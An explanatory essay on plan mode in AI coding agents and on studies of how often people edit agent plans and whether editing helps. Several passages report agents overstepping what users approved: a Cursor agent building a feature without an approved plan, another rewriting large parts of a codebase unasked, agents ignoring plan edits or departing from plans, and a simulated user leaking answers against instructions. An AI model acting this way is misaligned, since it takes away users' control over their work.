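The programmer Armin Ronacher rarely used plan mode and wanted to know what he was missing, so he examined how Claude Code implements it. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, found that it consisted mostly of text:

1. When the user enters plan mode, Claude Code adds a prompt telling the model that the user doesn't want it to act yet. The model must not change anything except one plan file. Claude Code repeats this reminder as the session continues.
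2. The prompt suggests four phases. The model reads the code and asks questions, designs an approach, checks the design against the request, and writes the final plan.
3. The model writes the plan as an ordinary Markdown file in Claude Code's own plans folder, apparently with the same tool that it uses to edit code.
4. The model calls a tool to signal that it has finished planning. The call doesn't contain the plan. Claude Code reads the file and shows its contents to the user.
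5. If the user approves, the agent starts working from the file.

The model can also call the tool that enters plan mode, without the user asking for it.

The prompt tells the model to keep the plan short enough to scan and to include only its recommended approach, so the user doesn't see the alternatives it rejected. A Leeds user would get the plan for the cheapest room and might never learn that the agent had considered the nearest one. Cocoa, by contrast, offers several drafts to choose from.

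Ronacher found that Claude Code left the model's editing tools available during planning and relied on a prompt to stop the model from using them. He had expected the software to remove the tools. He concluded that a user could get similar behaviour, except for the approval screen at the end, by pasting in a similar prompt. He preferred to plan in a file that he could see and edit, and complained that Claude Code hid its plan file in a folder.

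Some of this has changed, or at least Anthropic now documents it differently. Ctrl+G opens the plan for editing, and Claude Code blocks other edits until the user approves the plan, except where bypass permissions are available. The block may not be new, because Ronacher normally gave the agent all permissions and may have seen only the exception. Where auto mode is available, the classifier now reviews the commands the agent runs while planning by default. Ronacher gave up on early versions partly because they kept asking him to approve such commands.

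Another setting adds an option to approve the plan and clear the planning conversation. This should help the agent follow the user's edits, because the discarded drafts are no longer in its context.

Other companies also describe limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a programming agent that, in plan mode, can use only some of its tools and can't modify any files except its plans. The editing tools in xAI's agent reject changes to every file but the plan, even if the user has chosen to approve everything automatically. Users can comment on a selected line of the plan before they approve it. Microsoft warns that a prompt asking an ordinary agent to plan and wait will guide its behaviour but won't change its permissions.

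### The plan file and the to-do list

A coding agent often keeps a plan file and a to-do list, which look alike. The agent writes the plan file before starting work so that the user can read and correct it. The file may cover the approach, the files to change and how to test the result, and the user can keep it after the session ends. The agent uses the to-do list to track its own progress within the session.

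For Docker's own agent, *Plan Tool* recommends plans for shared, free-form documents and to-do lists for lightweight tasks within a session. Microsoft's *Planning in VS Code chat* describes to-do lists as a way to keep the agent focused and track its progress.

The difference matters when the user edits one list and the agent follows the other. Suppose the agent turns the Leeds plan into a to-do list that includes "pay the deposit". If the user then deletes the payment from the plan file, it may remain on the to-do list, and the agent may still make it.

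Some products put the task list inside the plan, so editing a task should also edit the plan. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line agent saves a file called plan.md with a checkbox for each task, which the user can open and edit with Ctrl+Y. Cursor puts to-do items inside the plan and says users can add or remove them, although one user found that an item could be emptied but not deleted.

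Users can also build such a list without plan mode. GitHub suggests asking the agent to write every error it finds into a checklist file and tick each one off as it fixes it. For jobs that take hours, OpenAI recommends a template called PLANS.md, described in *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*. These are ordinary files, so users can read them without a special interface.

### Faults that Cursor users reported

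Users on Cursor's forum have described ways plan mode can go wrong. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problems are.

In October 2025, a Cursor user corrected file paths in a plan, but the corrections had no effect, even after the user started a separate agent and gave it the edited plan. In the forum thread *Models ignore manual plan edits*, Cursor suggested keeping plans in ordinary Markdown files outside plan mode. The thread later closed automatically without any announcement of a fix.

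A second fault let the agent skip planning when the user didn't answer a prompt. In the February 2026 thread *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user had asked the agent to enter plan mode to build a feature. Cursor displayed a prompt to confirm the switch. When the user didn't respond, the prompt disappeared and the agent built the feature without a plan. Cursor called this a known issue and suggested a written rule telling the agent never to edit files in plan mode and to wait for approval, but said the rule would only make the fault less frequent. No fix appears in the thread.

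In *Cursor unable to edit a plan*, also from February 2026, the agent could write a plan but couldn't revise it. When asked for changes, it said it couldn't access the place where Cursor stored the plan and put a new file in the user's project instead, leaving the plan on the user's screen unchanged. Another user in the thread, working in plan mode, told the agent that some of the code it had found was obsolete and could be ignored. The agent began rewriting large portions of the code, and the user had to stop it and undo the changes.

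The first user thought version 2.5.25 had solved the problem, then saw it return in the same version. Another user gave up and went back to 2.5.20, which worked for them. The user in the other thread had seen the confirmation prompt time out in 2.5.20.

Complaints about plan mode continued into November 2026. In recent titles on Cursor's forum, users complained about a lost plan that couldn't be built and plan links that no longer opened. People also asked to be able to comment on individual lines and to see changes to a plan marked in red and green. None of the 30 titles from late September to early November mentions ignored hand edits, which is weak evidence that Cursor has fixed the fault.

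### The dispute over plan mode

Plan mode spread quickly. Cieślak and Appleton date Claude Code's version to June 2025 and note that Cline, a lesser-known agent, had one earlier. GitHub (2026) added plan mode to Copilot's command-line version in January, calling it one of its users' most requested features. In May, Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026) introduced a planning agent for Visual Studio, partly because users had asked to edit plans directly. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, recommends beginning every session in plan mode, partly because a written plan lets colleagues review an approach they otherwise wouldn't see until the code was finished.

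Not everyone wanted a plan mode. Ronacher mentioned in 2025 that the agent Amp was removing its own and that another agent, pi, had never had one. In the forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, users of Google's Antigravity missed the button that had controlled planning. Some wanted to make the agent plan, while others had already written detailed plans and wanted to stop it from planning.

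Nadeem (2026) makes the fullest case against plan mode in *Plan mode is dead*. Nadeem built Nuanced, a desktop programming app in which the user and the agent settled open questions and produced a lasting specification before any coding began, but it failed. Nadeem now says plans have served two purposes. One was to give the agent precise enough instructions, and better models are making that unnecessary. The other was to help people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks this matters more than ever but that plans are a poor way to do it, especially for someone running several agents at once.

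The argument draws on what went wrong with Nuanced:

- Thinking a problem through turned out to be different from having a document about it. Early users had little appetite for the document.
- Every decision that a model could make reliably was one fewer to put to the user.
- The specifications were long, and Nadeem found AI-written text hard to read. The team added a guided tour of the important parts, which put yet more text on the screen.
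- The app made users finish planning before they could build, but people often learn what they want by trying something and changing their minds.

The last two objections apply to one kind of plan mode. Cocoa partly avoids both because its plans are short and users can revise them after each result. The second objection is harder to answer, but it covers only decisions that a model can get right from the information it has. A better model would still lack the information that two of the Leeds guests can't walk far. It might prompt the user for that information, though, and then a good question would be more useful to the user than a plan.

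Cieślak and Appleton, of GitHub's research group GitHub Next, draw the opposite conclusion from the same improvement in models. They argue that because agents can do most of the coding, the important work is now planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and that planning matters more because everything else follows from it. They also think that people can no longer redirect decisions once the agent has begun, so the plan has to be good from the start.

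That last claim is too strong. In its instructions for Copilot, GitHub tells users to interrupt the agent and redirect it. A better argument would be that late changes require more rework, because the agent can build a great deal on a bad decision in a few minutes.

They object to tools that make a user read a long plan, remember every objection, and type them all into one chat box in the hope that the agent deals with each. They point out that a user who has answered 37 questions still can't be sure the plan reflects the answers. They overstate how little users can edit, since Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot all document editing by hand, and Nadeem mentions that Codex now has annotations. But opening a 3,000-word file in a text editor doesn't make it much easier to question one paragraph.

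They propose attaching separate conversations to separate parts of a plan. People might use one to ask the agent for more research, another to argue with colleagues about a choice, and a third to try out several designs. Their research prototype, Chopin, is meant for a whole team to plan in together, because no single developer knows everything that a product manager, a designer and an engineer know between them. Better models weaken this argument less than the rest of their case. In the Leeds example, one person may be paying for the room and another inviting the guests, and they can agree on a plan before the agent spends any money.

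Neither side offers much evidence from ordinary use. Nadeem's evidence is one failed product, which might have failed for other reasons, and Chopin is too new for many teams to have tried it. *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (Kellogg, 2026) describes job interviews in which 10 to 15 candidates each built a small web app with any AI tools they liked. Candidates who spent more time planning had longer and more complex implementations. Kellogg called the correlation almost perfect but didn't know the reason for it. Long planning may have produced overcomplicated designs, or the candidates who found the task hardest may have planned the most.

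Plans may also stay in use because they can save money. Microsoft suggests planning with a strong model and handing the plan to a cheaper one, though it warns that retries and rework can cancel the savings. The cheaper model would still need the precise instructions that Nadeem expects the best models to do without.

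## How often people edit plans, and what they change

In two studies with a researcher present, roughly 40% to 60% of participants changed the agent's first plan. In another such study, participants edited about a third of the steps. There seem to be no public counts of how often people edit plans in everyday use, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from plan files saved with public code, interviews and a survey of programmers, and the few usage figures that companies release.

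### Cocoa in the lab

Feng and colleagues published the most detailed count of plan edits. Between October and December 2024, they tested Cocoa with 14 doctoral students and two postdocs in or near computer science. Each participant worked on two unfinished questions from their own research notes, spending 25 minutes on one with Cocoa and 25 minutes on the other with a chat window beside an ordinary document editor. Both setups used the same GPT-4o agent with the same paper-search tools.

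| In Cocoa | Count | Share of completed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 86 | |
| Edits to a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Steps reassigned | 15 | 17.4% |
| Steps added | 12 | 14.0% |
| Steps deleted | 4 | 4.7% |
| Times the system replanned | 14 | |

The paper's table gives 36.5% for the edits, which looks like a misprint, since 28 of 86 is 32.6%, the figure in the text. Even 32.6% is approximate. It would be lower if some people edited the same step twice, and higher if the 86 steps include ones that users added, because then the agent wrote fewer than 86.

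The 16 participants made 59 changes to their plans, an average of nearly four each, but accepted most steps as the agent had written them. They also kept most of the results. Each step produced an average of 12.9 items, such as papers or search terms, and participants deleted an average of 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues don't report how many participants left their plans unchanged, so a few people could have made a large share of the changes.

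In the examples from the study, people mostly changed the plan after seeing results. One participant reran a paper search to cover the journals and conferences they preferred, then updated later steps. Another read the agent's summaries and added a last step asking what to look into next. A third deleted a search for papers on self-driving cars because the topic was a distraction. An interface that allowed edits only before the agent started would have prevented the first two changes.

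Most participants gave every step to the agent, including the higher-level ones that Cocoa had assigned to them by default, so the 15 reassignments don't mean that people were taking work back from the agent. Some were curious how the agent would do, and one said the session was too short to do the steps personally.

Feng and colleagues also measured how people spent the 25 minutes. They matched each activity in Cocoa with the nearest equivalent in chat.

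| Activity in Cocoa | Nearest equivalent in chat | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | The same | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Making and editing the plan | Asking the agent for something new | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Carrying out steps and correcting results | Asking the agent to change its output | 15.2% | 3.1% |

People spent the remaining time waiting for the system or answering the researcher's questions. Planning took only about a minute longer in Cocoa, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger change was that people read less and corrected more, spending nearly four minutes on the agent's results instead of less than one. These times aren't exactly comparable, because the Cocoa figure includes any steps people did themselves. One researcher ran every session and labelled the recordings.

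Afterwards, participants rated both systems out of 5. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system towards something helpful was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. The median for ease of use was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, but the difference was not significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in ease of use. The comparison also can't separate the effect of editing the plan from the effect of correcting each step's results, because the chat version offered neither.

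### A week with Cocoa

Feng and colleagues then invited all 16 participants to use Cocoa for seven days on a research project of their own, and seven agreed. They aimed to use it for at least 90 minutes over the week. The researchers checked the logs for fairly regular activity and interviewed all seven at the end.

People kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab. These included strategic decisions, writing arguments, running experiments, reading papers closely and working out what was new about their project. One participant had the agent look up the key literature, personally added material from interview notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. Another often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, saying "I don't trust the agent".

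Participants had little choice about some of these steps. Cocoa's agent couldn't run code, so it couldn't have run most experiments, and it had no access to what people had heard in an interview unless they wrote it down. Their choices also depended on the stage of the project. The participant with the interview notes would have given the agent more steps during early exploration.

Feng and colleagues give no counts for the week, so the evidence for the shift is what they saw in people's plans and heard in the interviews. The seven volunteers may also have liked Cocoa more than the nine who didn't take part. Still, the change suggests that one short session poorly predicts how people would divide work with the agent once they knew it.

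### Magentic-UI: before and during the run

Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for the first time. Ten had used a research agent in the previous month and six had used an agent that operates a computer. After a demonstration, each person ran three tasks at once. The tasks were to order a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant, collect tuna appetizer recipes from a cooking site in a spreadsheet file, and work out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money.

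Seven of the 12 edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed some aspect of it while the agent was working. The participant numbers in the paper show how the two groups overlap:

| | Changed the plan during the run | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the plan before the run | 6 | 1 |
| Did not edit it before the run | 4 | 1 |

On these tasks, six of the seven people who edited the plan at the start changed it again later. People stepped in for various reasons, including the agent's slowness and mistakes. In one case, the agent chose Monday prices after the user had asked for a weekend day.

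Mozannar and colleagues don't count how many of the later changes worked. Three people complained that the agent hadn't taken in their changes, but two of them also liked how it adapted the plan when it ran into errors, so it may have responded better to errors than to users' changes.

People who left the plan alone didn't necessarily agree with it, so a count of edits can miss problems that participants noticed but let pass. The one participant in neither group said they were lenient about plans because they were new to the interface and didn't clearly understand how it worked. When that person noticed that the agent had found five of the six recipes, they decided five was probably enough. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website for prices but trusted the agent anyway.

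The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Nine of the 12 participants agreed that it was easy to use, and 11 did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may not need much help with web tasks, or that the format may not suit frequent use. Eight participants complained about delays.

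### Why the rates differ

Cocoa's figure is the share of steps that people edited (32.6%), while Magentic-UI's is the share of people who edited plans before the run (58%), so the two can't be compared directly. If people had edited Cocoa's steps at random, about 69% of three-step plans would contain at least one edited step. Real edits probably cluster in a few plans, which would lower that figure. By this rough estimate, Cocoa's rate could be close to Magentic-UI's.

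The rate was lower in the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, where 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan. Participants probably had less to correct because they had already answered the agent's questions.

How often people edit also depends on the task. Mozannar and colleagues chose their tasks partly because they were likely to make people use the features under study. AMBIPOM's participants performed dozens of operations per task, but their job was to repair plans that could contain errors. In all these studies, participants had just learned about the editing controls and used them with a researcher present, so they probably edited more than people would in ordinary work.

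### Plan files in public code

Developers can save a programming agent's plan alongside their code, so some plans can be studied outside the lab. In May 2026, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plan files in the folders associated with Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). They found 85 files in 10 projects. One Salesforce project held 66 of the files, and one developer had contributed 67.

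Only seven of the 85 files changed after the developer first saved them to the project's shared history. This doesn't show that people rarely edit plans, because Git, the system that keeps the history, records a version only when a developer deliberately saves, or commits, it. If a developer corrects a plan four times, approves it, lets the agent write the code, and then commits the plan and code together, the history contains only the final plan. Developers also have little reason to revise a plan once the work is finished.

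Most plans probably never reach a public project. They may stay on the developer's computer, as Claude Code's plans normally do, or go into a general documentation folder that the search didn't cover. Developers can also delete a plan file before anyone looks, or combine several commits into one, which removes the versions in between. Even the seven revised files don't show whether a person or an agent made the changes.

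The files are more useful as evidence of what there is to edit. They averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. Fifty-four of the 85 had sections on the steps to carry out, 46 on the files to change, and 40 on how to test the result. Someone checking a plan like this has to judge much more than the order of the steps. That may be one reason a developer would rather ask for a change in the chat than find the right paragraph and rewrite it.

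### What developers report

Interviews can reveal private editing that public files miss, but they depend on what people remember and choose to mention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used programming agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were wary of sharing details.

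These developers put a lot of effort into planning. They questioned the agent's choices, such as why it needed two classes when one might do. They told it which of several workable approaches to take and reminded it of their company's coding rules. When the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem, one developer wrote the most important code by hand and gave it to the agent. They also split large jobs into smaller ones they could test separately. Much of this happened in conversation, so counting edits to the plan's text would miss it.

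Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent work, and the researchers suspect this is because the jobs were small and finished quickly. Two developers found it inefficient and unreliable to correct an agent partway through. One of them stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again, saying that an agent given better directions still "doesn't get back on track". Participants in the Magentic-UI study had similar trouble.

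Five developers relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan", and raised anything they didn't like, without caring what the agent did in between. This habit makes careful plan editing more valuable, but it is risky because the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans.

The interviews took place before Cursor introduced its plan mode in October 2025, and agents have improved since then. The 17 interviewees were also heavy users at mostly well-funded companies, where they didn't have to worry much about the cost of rerunning an agent. Someone paying for each run might correct the agent partway through instead.

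In a later, larger study, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt began with the 2025 writings of four early adopters, including Armin Ronacher, the programmer who examined Claude Code's plan mode. They then surveyed developers in August and September 2026, recruiting through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they had 242, including 171 from people who used coding agents at least monthly. Of the respondents who named a country, 63% worked in Germany.

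The survey asked who should do each of 19 activities, from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table shows how the 171 agent users answered for the four activities closest to planning.

| Activity | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
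| Splitting work into pieces that a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Judging that a change is ready to release | 86% | 8% | 6% |

In 2025, the four early adopters split up the work themselves. By 2026, most agent users were willing to share this task with the agent or hand it over, a change that Ververs and colleagues attribute to better planning by the agents. If people edit according to these preferences, they will mostly change a plan's goals and its tests of success, and leave the list of steps to the agent. Respondents who didn't use agents wanted to leave more to people, and 55% said that people should split up the work.

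How closely people want to work with the agent also depends on the task. For a familiar change that is easy to check, 34% of agent users preferred to work hand in hand with the agent rather than divide the work and inspect the result. That share was 78% for an unfamiliar part of the system, where mistakes would be hard to spot. Average editing rates could therefore miss a large difference between routine and difficult work.

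In the 154 written answers, the most common way to divide the work was by phase. The developer and the agent settle the problem or the plan together, the agent does the work, and the developer reviews it. One person instead wanted the agent to raise a few important decisions at checkpoints along the way. However, the question asked for people's ideal way of working, even if they rarely managed it, so the answers may not show how often they discuss a plan with the agent or read it before approving it.

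In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues analysed records of 11,579 real sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot from 1,300 projects. Developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. This fits the Cocoa and Magentic-UI studies, where people often found out what to change only once they had seen some of the agent's work. The analysis doesn't show how often the developers had a plan in front of them.

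### What companies count

The companies that sell these agents could largely answer how often people edit plans, since their software can record when a user changes one, but none appears to have published a count.

In March 2026, GitHub stopped grouping plan mode with other custom modes in the usage figures it gives business customers and began reporting it separately, according to its announcement, *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode*. Each customer can now see how many requests its developers make in plan mode and which models they use. The figures are not public, and the announcement mentions no measure of how often developers edit plans.

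Anthropic classifies Claude Code sessions by their main purpose and puts 14% under planning or exploring. This doesn't measure use of plan mode, because each session goes into only one category. If a user spent ten minutes correcting a plan and the agent then built the feature, the session would probably count as writing code. Zed's *Agent Metrics*, a public page from the maker of a code editor, includes how long agents take to respond and how often they fail, but those figures don't cover plan edits.

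The most informative public number is Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, since many of those rejections are probably requests for changes. But the rate doesn't count people who correct the plan in a text editor and then approve it. It also doesn't show what people wanted to change, and some may have rejected the plan because they no longer wanted the work done.

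## Whether editing the plan improves the result

Users edit a plan to get a better result or to save themselves work later. In most experiments since 2024, people who could edit or steer the agent's steps felt more in control but got about the same results. Two tests found large gains, but the helper was a designer of the system in one and a simulated user with notes on the solution in the other.

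### The largest experiment

He and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in which an agent left out half of a currency exchange. They recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 248 after removing those who failed attention checks and four who had produced more than three poor plans. Removing those four may make editing look slightly more effective than it was.

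Each person worked through six tasks in one of four groups:

- 63 people left both the planning and the actions to the agent.
- 64 people checked the agent's actions but couldn't edit the plan.
- 61 people edited the plan but couldn't check the actions.
- 60 people did both.

The editors could retype, add, delete or split steps. The checkers could approve each action, correct it in words or choose a different one. Nobody could change the plan after the agent had started, so the experiment didn't test edits during a run.

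The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The currency and television repair plans had steps that didn't match the agent's actions one to one. The credit card plan had no step for finding the full card number, although the user had given only its last five digits.

He and colleagues measured:

- **Plan quality**, from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole task in full detail, 3 if a step would lead to the wrong action, and 1 if it left out part of the task.
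- **Accuracy**, meaning whether the agent got the right result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional search, didn't count as errors. A stricter score required exactly the expected actions.
- **Calibrated trust**, meaning whether people trusted the right things. They said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution. Trusting a plan that scored 5 counted as correct, and so did distrusting a worse one.
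- **Workload**, using the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

| Task | Original plan quality | Quality after editing | Correct: neither | Correct: checked actions | Correct: edited plan | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
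| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The researchers had made four predictions, and the results supported none of them:

1. *Editing would help people judge which plans to trust.* All four groups were right 50% or 51% of the time. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would have scored 50%. Among people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan.
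2. *Editing would improve the results.* It helped with the currency task and hurt with the alarms. The other differences were too small or too inconsistent to count.
3. *Checking actions would help people judge whether the agent had carried out the task correctly.* The groups scored between 64% and 66%.
4. *Checking actions would improve the results.* It clearly did so only for the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even there, more than three-quarters of the checkers ended up with a wrong result.

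For the last two predictions, He and colleagues left out the cases in which a user's edits had made the plan worse. This kept damage from the planning stage out of the comparison, but it also limited those two tests to the more successful editors.

### Edits that made good plans worse

Edits caused a statistically significant drop in the average quality of four of the six plans, including all three that started out sound. Some of that was unavoidable, because a plan that already scores 5 can't improve. But the repair plan had room to improve and got worse too, and the damage to the alarm plan also made its result worse.

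In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The original plan was correct, and the agent set the alarms correctly for about 92% of the people who left it alone and about 78% of those who could edit it. The study by He and colleagues doesn't explain what went wrong. The plan's first heading was "Set the alarm for every day", while the line below gave Monday to Friday, so some people may have thought the plan was wrong and tried to fix it.

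The editing tools may also have contributed. Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deleting a step also removed every step nested beneath it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

Whether editing pays off on average therefore depends on how many plans are flawed. Suppose *f* is the share of flawed plans, *g* is how much editing raises the success rate on those, and *h* is how much it lowers the success rate on good ones. Editing helps on average when

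*f* × *g* > (1 − *f*) × *h*

For the currency task, *g* was about 0.115, and for the alarm task, *h* was about 0.135. If every plan resembled one of these two, editing would help on average only when more than 54% of plans were flawed. This figure is only an illustration, because these two tasks had the clearest effects. Still, a fairly small chance of damage can easily cancel the benefit of editing when most plans are already good.

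Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It lowered people's confidence in the plan but didn't make them better at judging which plans to trust. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The experiment has limits that could bias its results in either direction. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which often failed even with a top-rated plan. A better agent would make correcting a plan more useful by carrying it out properly, but it would also write fewer plans that needed correcting. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people considered risky, and all three sound ones were for low-risk tasks, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate. The participants were carrying out somebody else's wishes, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result.

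### Rescuing failed runs

*Plover* describes a more encouraging test, using 38 tasks in web browsers and office software that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reportedly failed. Plover first attempted all 38 without help, succeeding on 12, partly succeeding on 10 and failing on 16.

They then reran the 26 unsuccessful tasks with a person using all of Plover's correction tools.

| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Failure with help |
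|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 26 tasks, 23 improved and 17 fully succeeded, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task, each taking less than 30 seconds. Every browser task succeeded. Tasks that used several programs needed the most help and accounted for two of the three remaining failures.

The paper's first author did the intervening, and knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. The designers call the result an upper bound, and say they wanted to know whether such failures could be repaired at all before testing whether ordinary users could do it. The times also exclude the effort of watching the agent and noticing that something had gone wrong.

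Nobody tested how often Plover would succeed on a second attempt without help. It had already succeeded alone on 12 of 38 tasks that another setup had failed, so one failed attempt doesn't mean that the next will fail. At the same rate, it would have completed about eight of the 26 rerun tasks without help. The true number is probably lower, because the 26 were the harder tasks.

The test also provides little evidence about editing the plan by hand. The designers report that typed guidance resolved 11 cases, while drawings and the system's own recovery steps resolved nine each, with some overlap. They don't give a count for direct edits.

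In a separate test, the designers evaluated Plover's plans without a person involved. They recorded 25 short sequences of actions in a browser or spreadsheet, had a model infer the user's likely request from each, and gave that request to Plover. Nearly all of the planned steps (97%) were specific enough to carry out, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the original sequences, and the order matched poorly. Users might therefore have plenty to correct, but the mismatch might also mean that the inferred requests were vague or that there was more than one good way to do the tasks.

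### A simulated user with the solution notes

Mozannar and colleagues also scored the answers in their simulated-user test of Magentic-UI. The 162 GAIA questions involve browsing the web, reading files and sometimes running code. The simulated user commented on the plan before the agents started and responded if they asked for help. If the agents finished without an answer, the simulated user gave its own.

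| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Agents alone, on GPT-4o | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user on GPT-4o that had notes on each question | 51.9% |

The notes raised accuracy by 71% in relative terms, although the agents rarely asked for help. Much of the gain may have come from the simulated user answering the questions, so the result may overstate how much a little human attention helps.

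The notes came from people who had solved the questions, and they often contained the answer. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions. The researchers had told it not to give the answer away, but it did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves, or about eight more. The whole gain was about 35 questions, so in the worst case, answers that the simulated user gave or leaked could account for all of it. The real share is probably smaller, since some of the answers it gave may have been wrong.

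A simpler alternative to getting help from the stronger model is to run the agents on it. When the researchers ran the agents on o4-mini without any user, they got 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions, similar to the score with the stronger model's help. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but this suggests that a stronger adviser helped about as much as a stronger agent.

Mozannar and colleagues describe the simulation as a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user can step in at any time. That holds for a user who knows how to solve the task, but few users have a written solution. The test also combined comments on the plan, help during the run and final answers, so it can't show how much the plan contributed. It does support the narrower claim that a user with information the agent lacks can help a great deal.

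### Feeling in control of data analysis

In two studies of data work, people felt more control over the agent's steps, but measures of their success barely moved.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The first was a chat tool that listed its assumptions, then wrote and ran code for the whole task. The second, Phasewise, showed editable assumptions about the data, then an editable plan, then the code. The third, Stepwise, showed editable assumptions and code for one step at a time.

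Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each tool. The researchers designed the tasks so that the AI would go wrong without human help. In one task, the AI had to find the five best-rated Nivea products in data that listed the brand under several names and had ratings that needed cleaning. When the researchers ran each task 10 times on each tool without human help, the AI failed every time.

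| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints that people needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average minutes per task | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

People felt significantly more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise and found it easier to step in and fix mistakes. But they didn't find either tool easier to steer overall, and they didn't feel more successful. The differences in hints and time could easily be due to chance, and too few tasks went unfinished to compare. The times are also rough because people were thinking aloud as they worked.

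Participants often said they had finished while a mistake remained, and the experimenter then gave them a hint and let them continue. Almost everyone eventually succeeded, which made it hard for any tool to show an advantage, so hints are a more informative measure than success. The number of hints fell from 13 to 8 with Stepwise. This may be a real improvement in checking, but the study, with 18 people, was too small to confirm it. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Kazemitabaar and colleagues leave the measurement of actual control to future work.

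Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested a newer design, PISTA, an Excel add-in that runs on Gemini 3.0 Flash. It lists its planned actions and the requirements it has inferred, which the user can change. After each significant step, it pauses to show and explain the formula, and the user can ask questions or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the old one.

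Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and one with a version that applied every change at once and then summarised what it had done. A financial analyst confirmed that the tasks were equally difficult. Each task had five requirements, such as a weighted revenue calculation or a rule for removing duplicates.

| Average | PISTA | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
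| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants rated PISTA more helpful, easier to guide and easier to understand than the plain version, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the spreadsheet. They also wrote fewer prompts, averaging 4.00 with the plain version and either 3.18 or 2.19 with PISTA (the paper gives both figures). The results were almost the same with both versions. However, the scores varied so much that the margin of error was probably around ±25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a large improvement or a large loss.

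Even without better spreadsheets, the better explanations are an objective gain. The researchers counted what people could say about the agent's steps and formulas, and those who had used PISTA could say about 50% more. That could matter to someone who has to defend the spreadsheet to a manager, much as MAPGEN's operators had to defend their schedules to the rover team.

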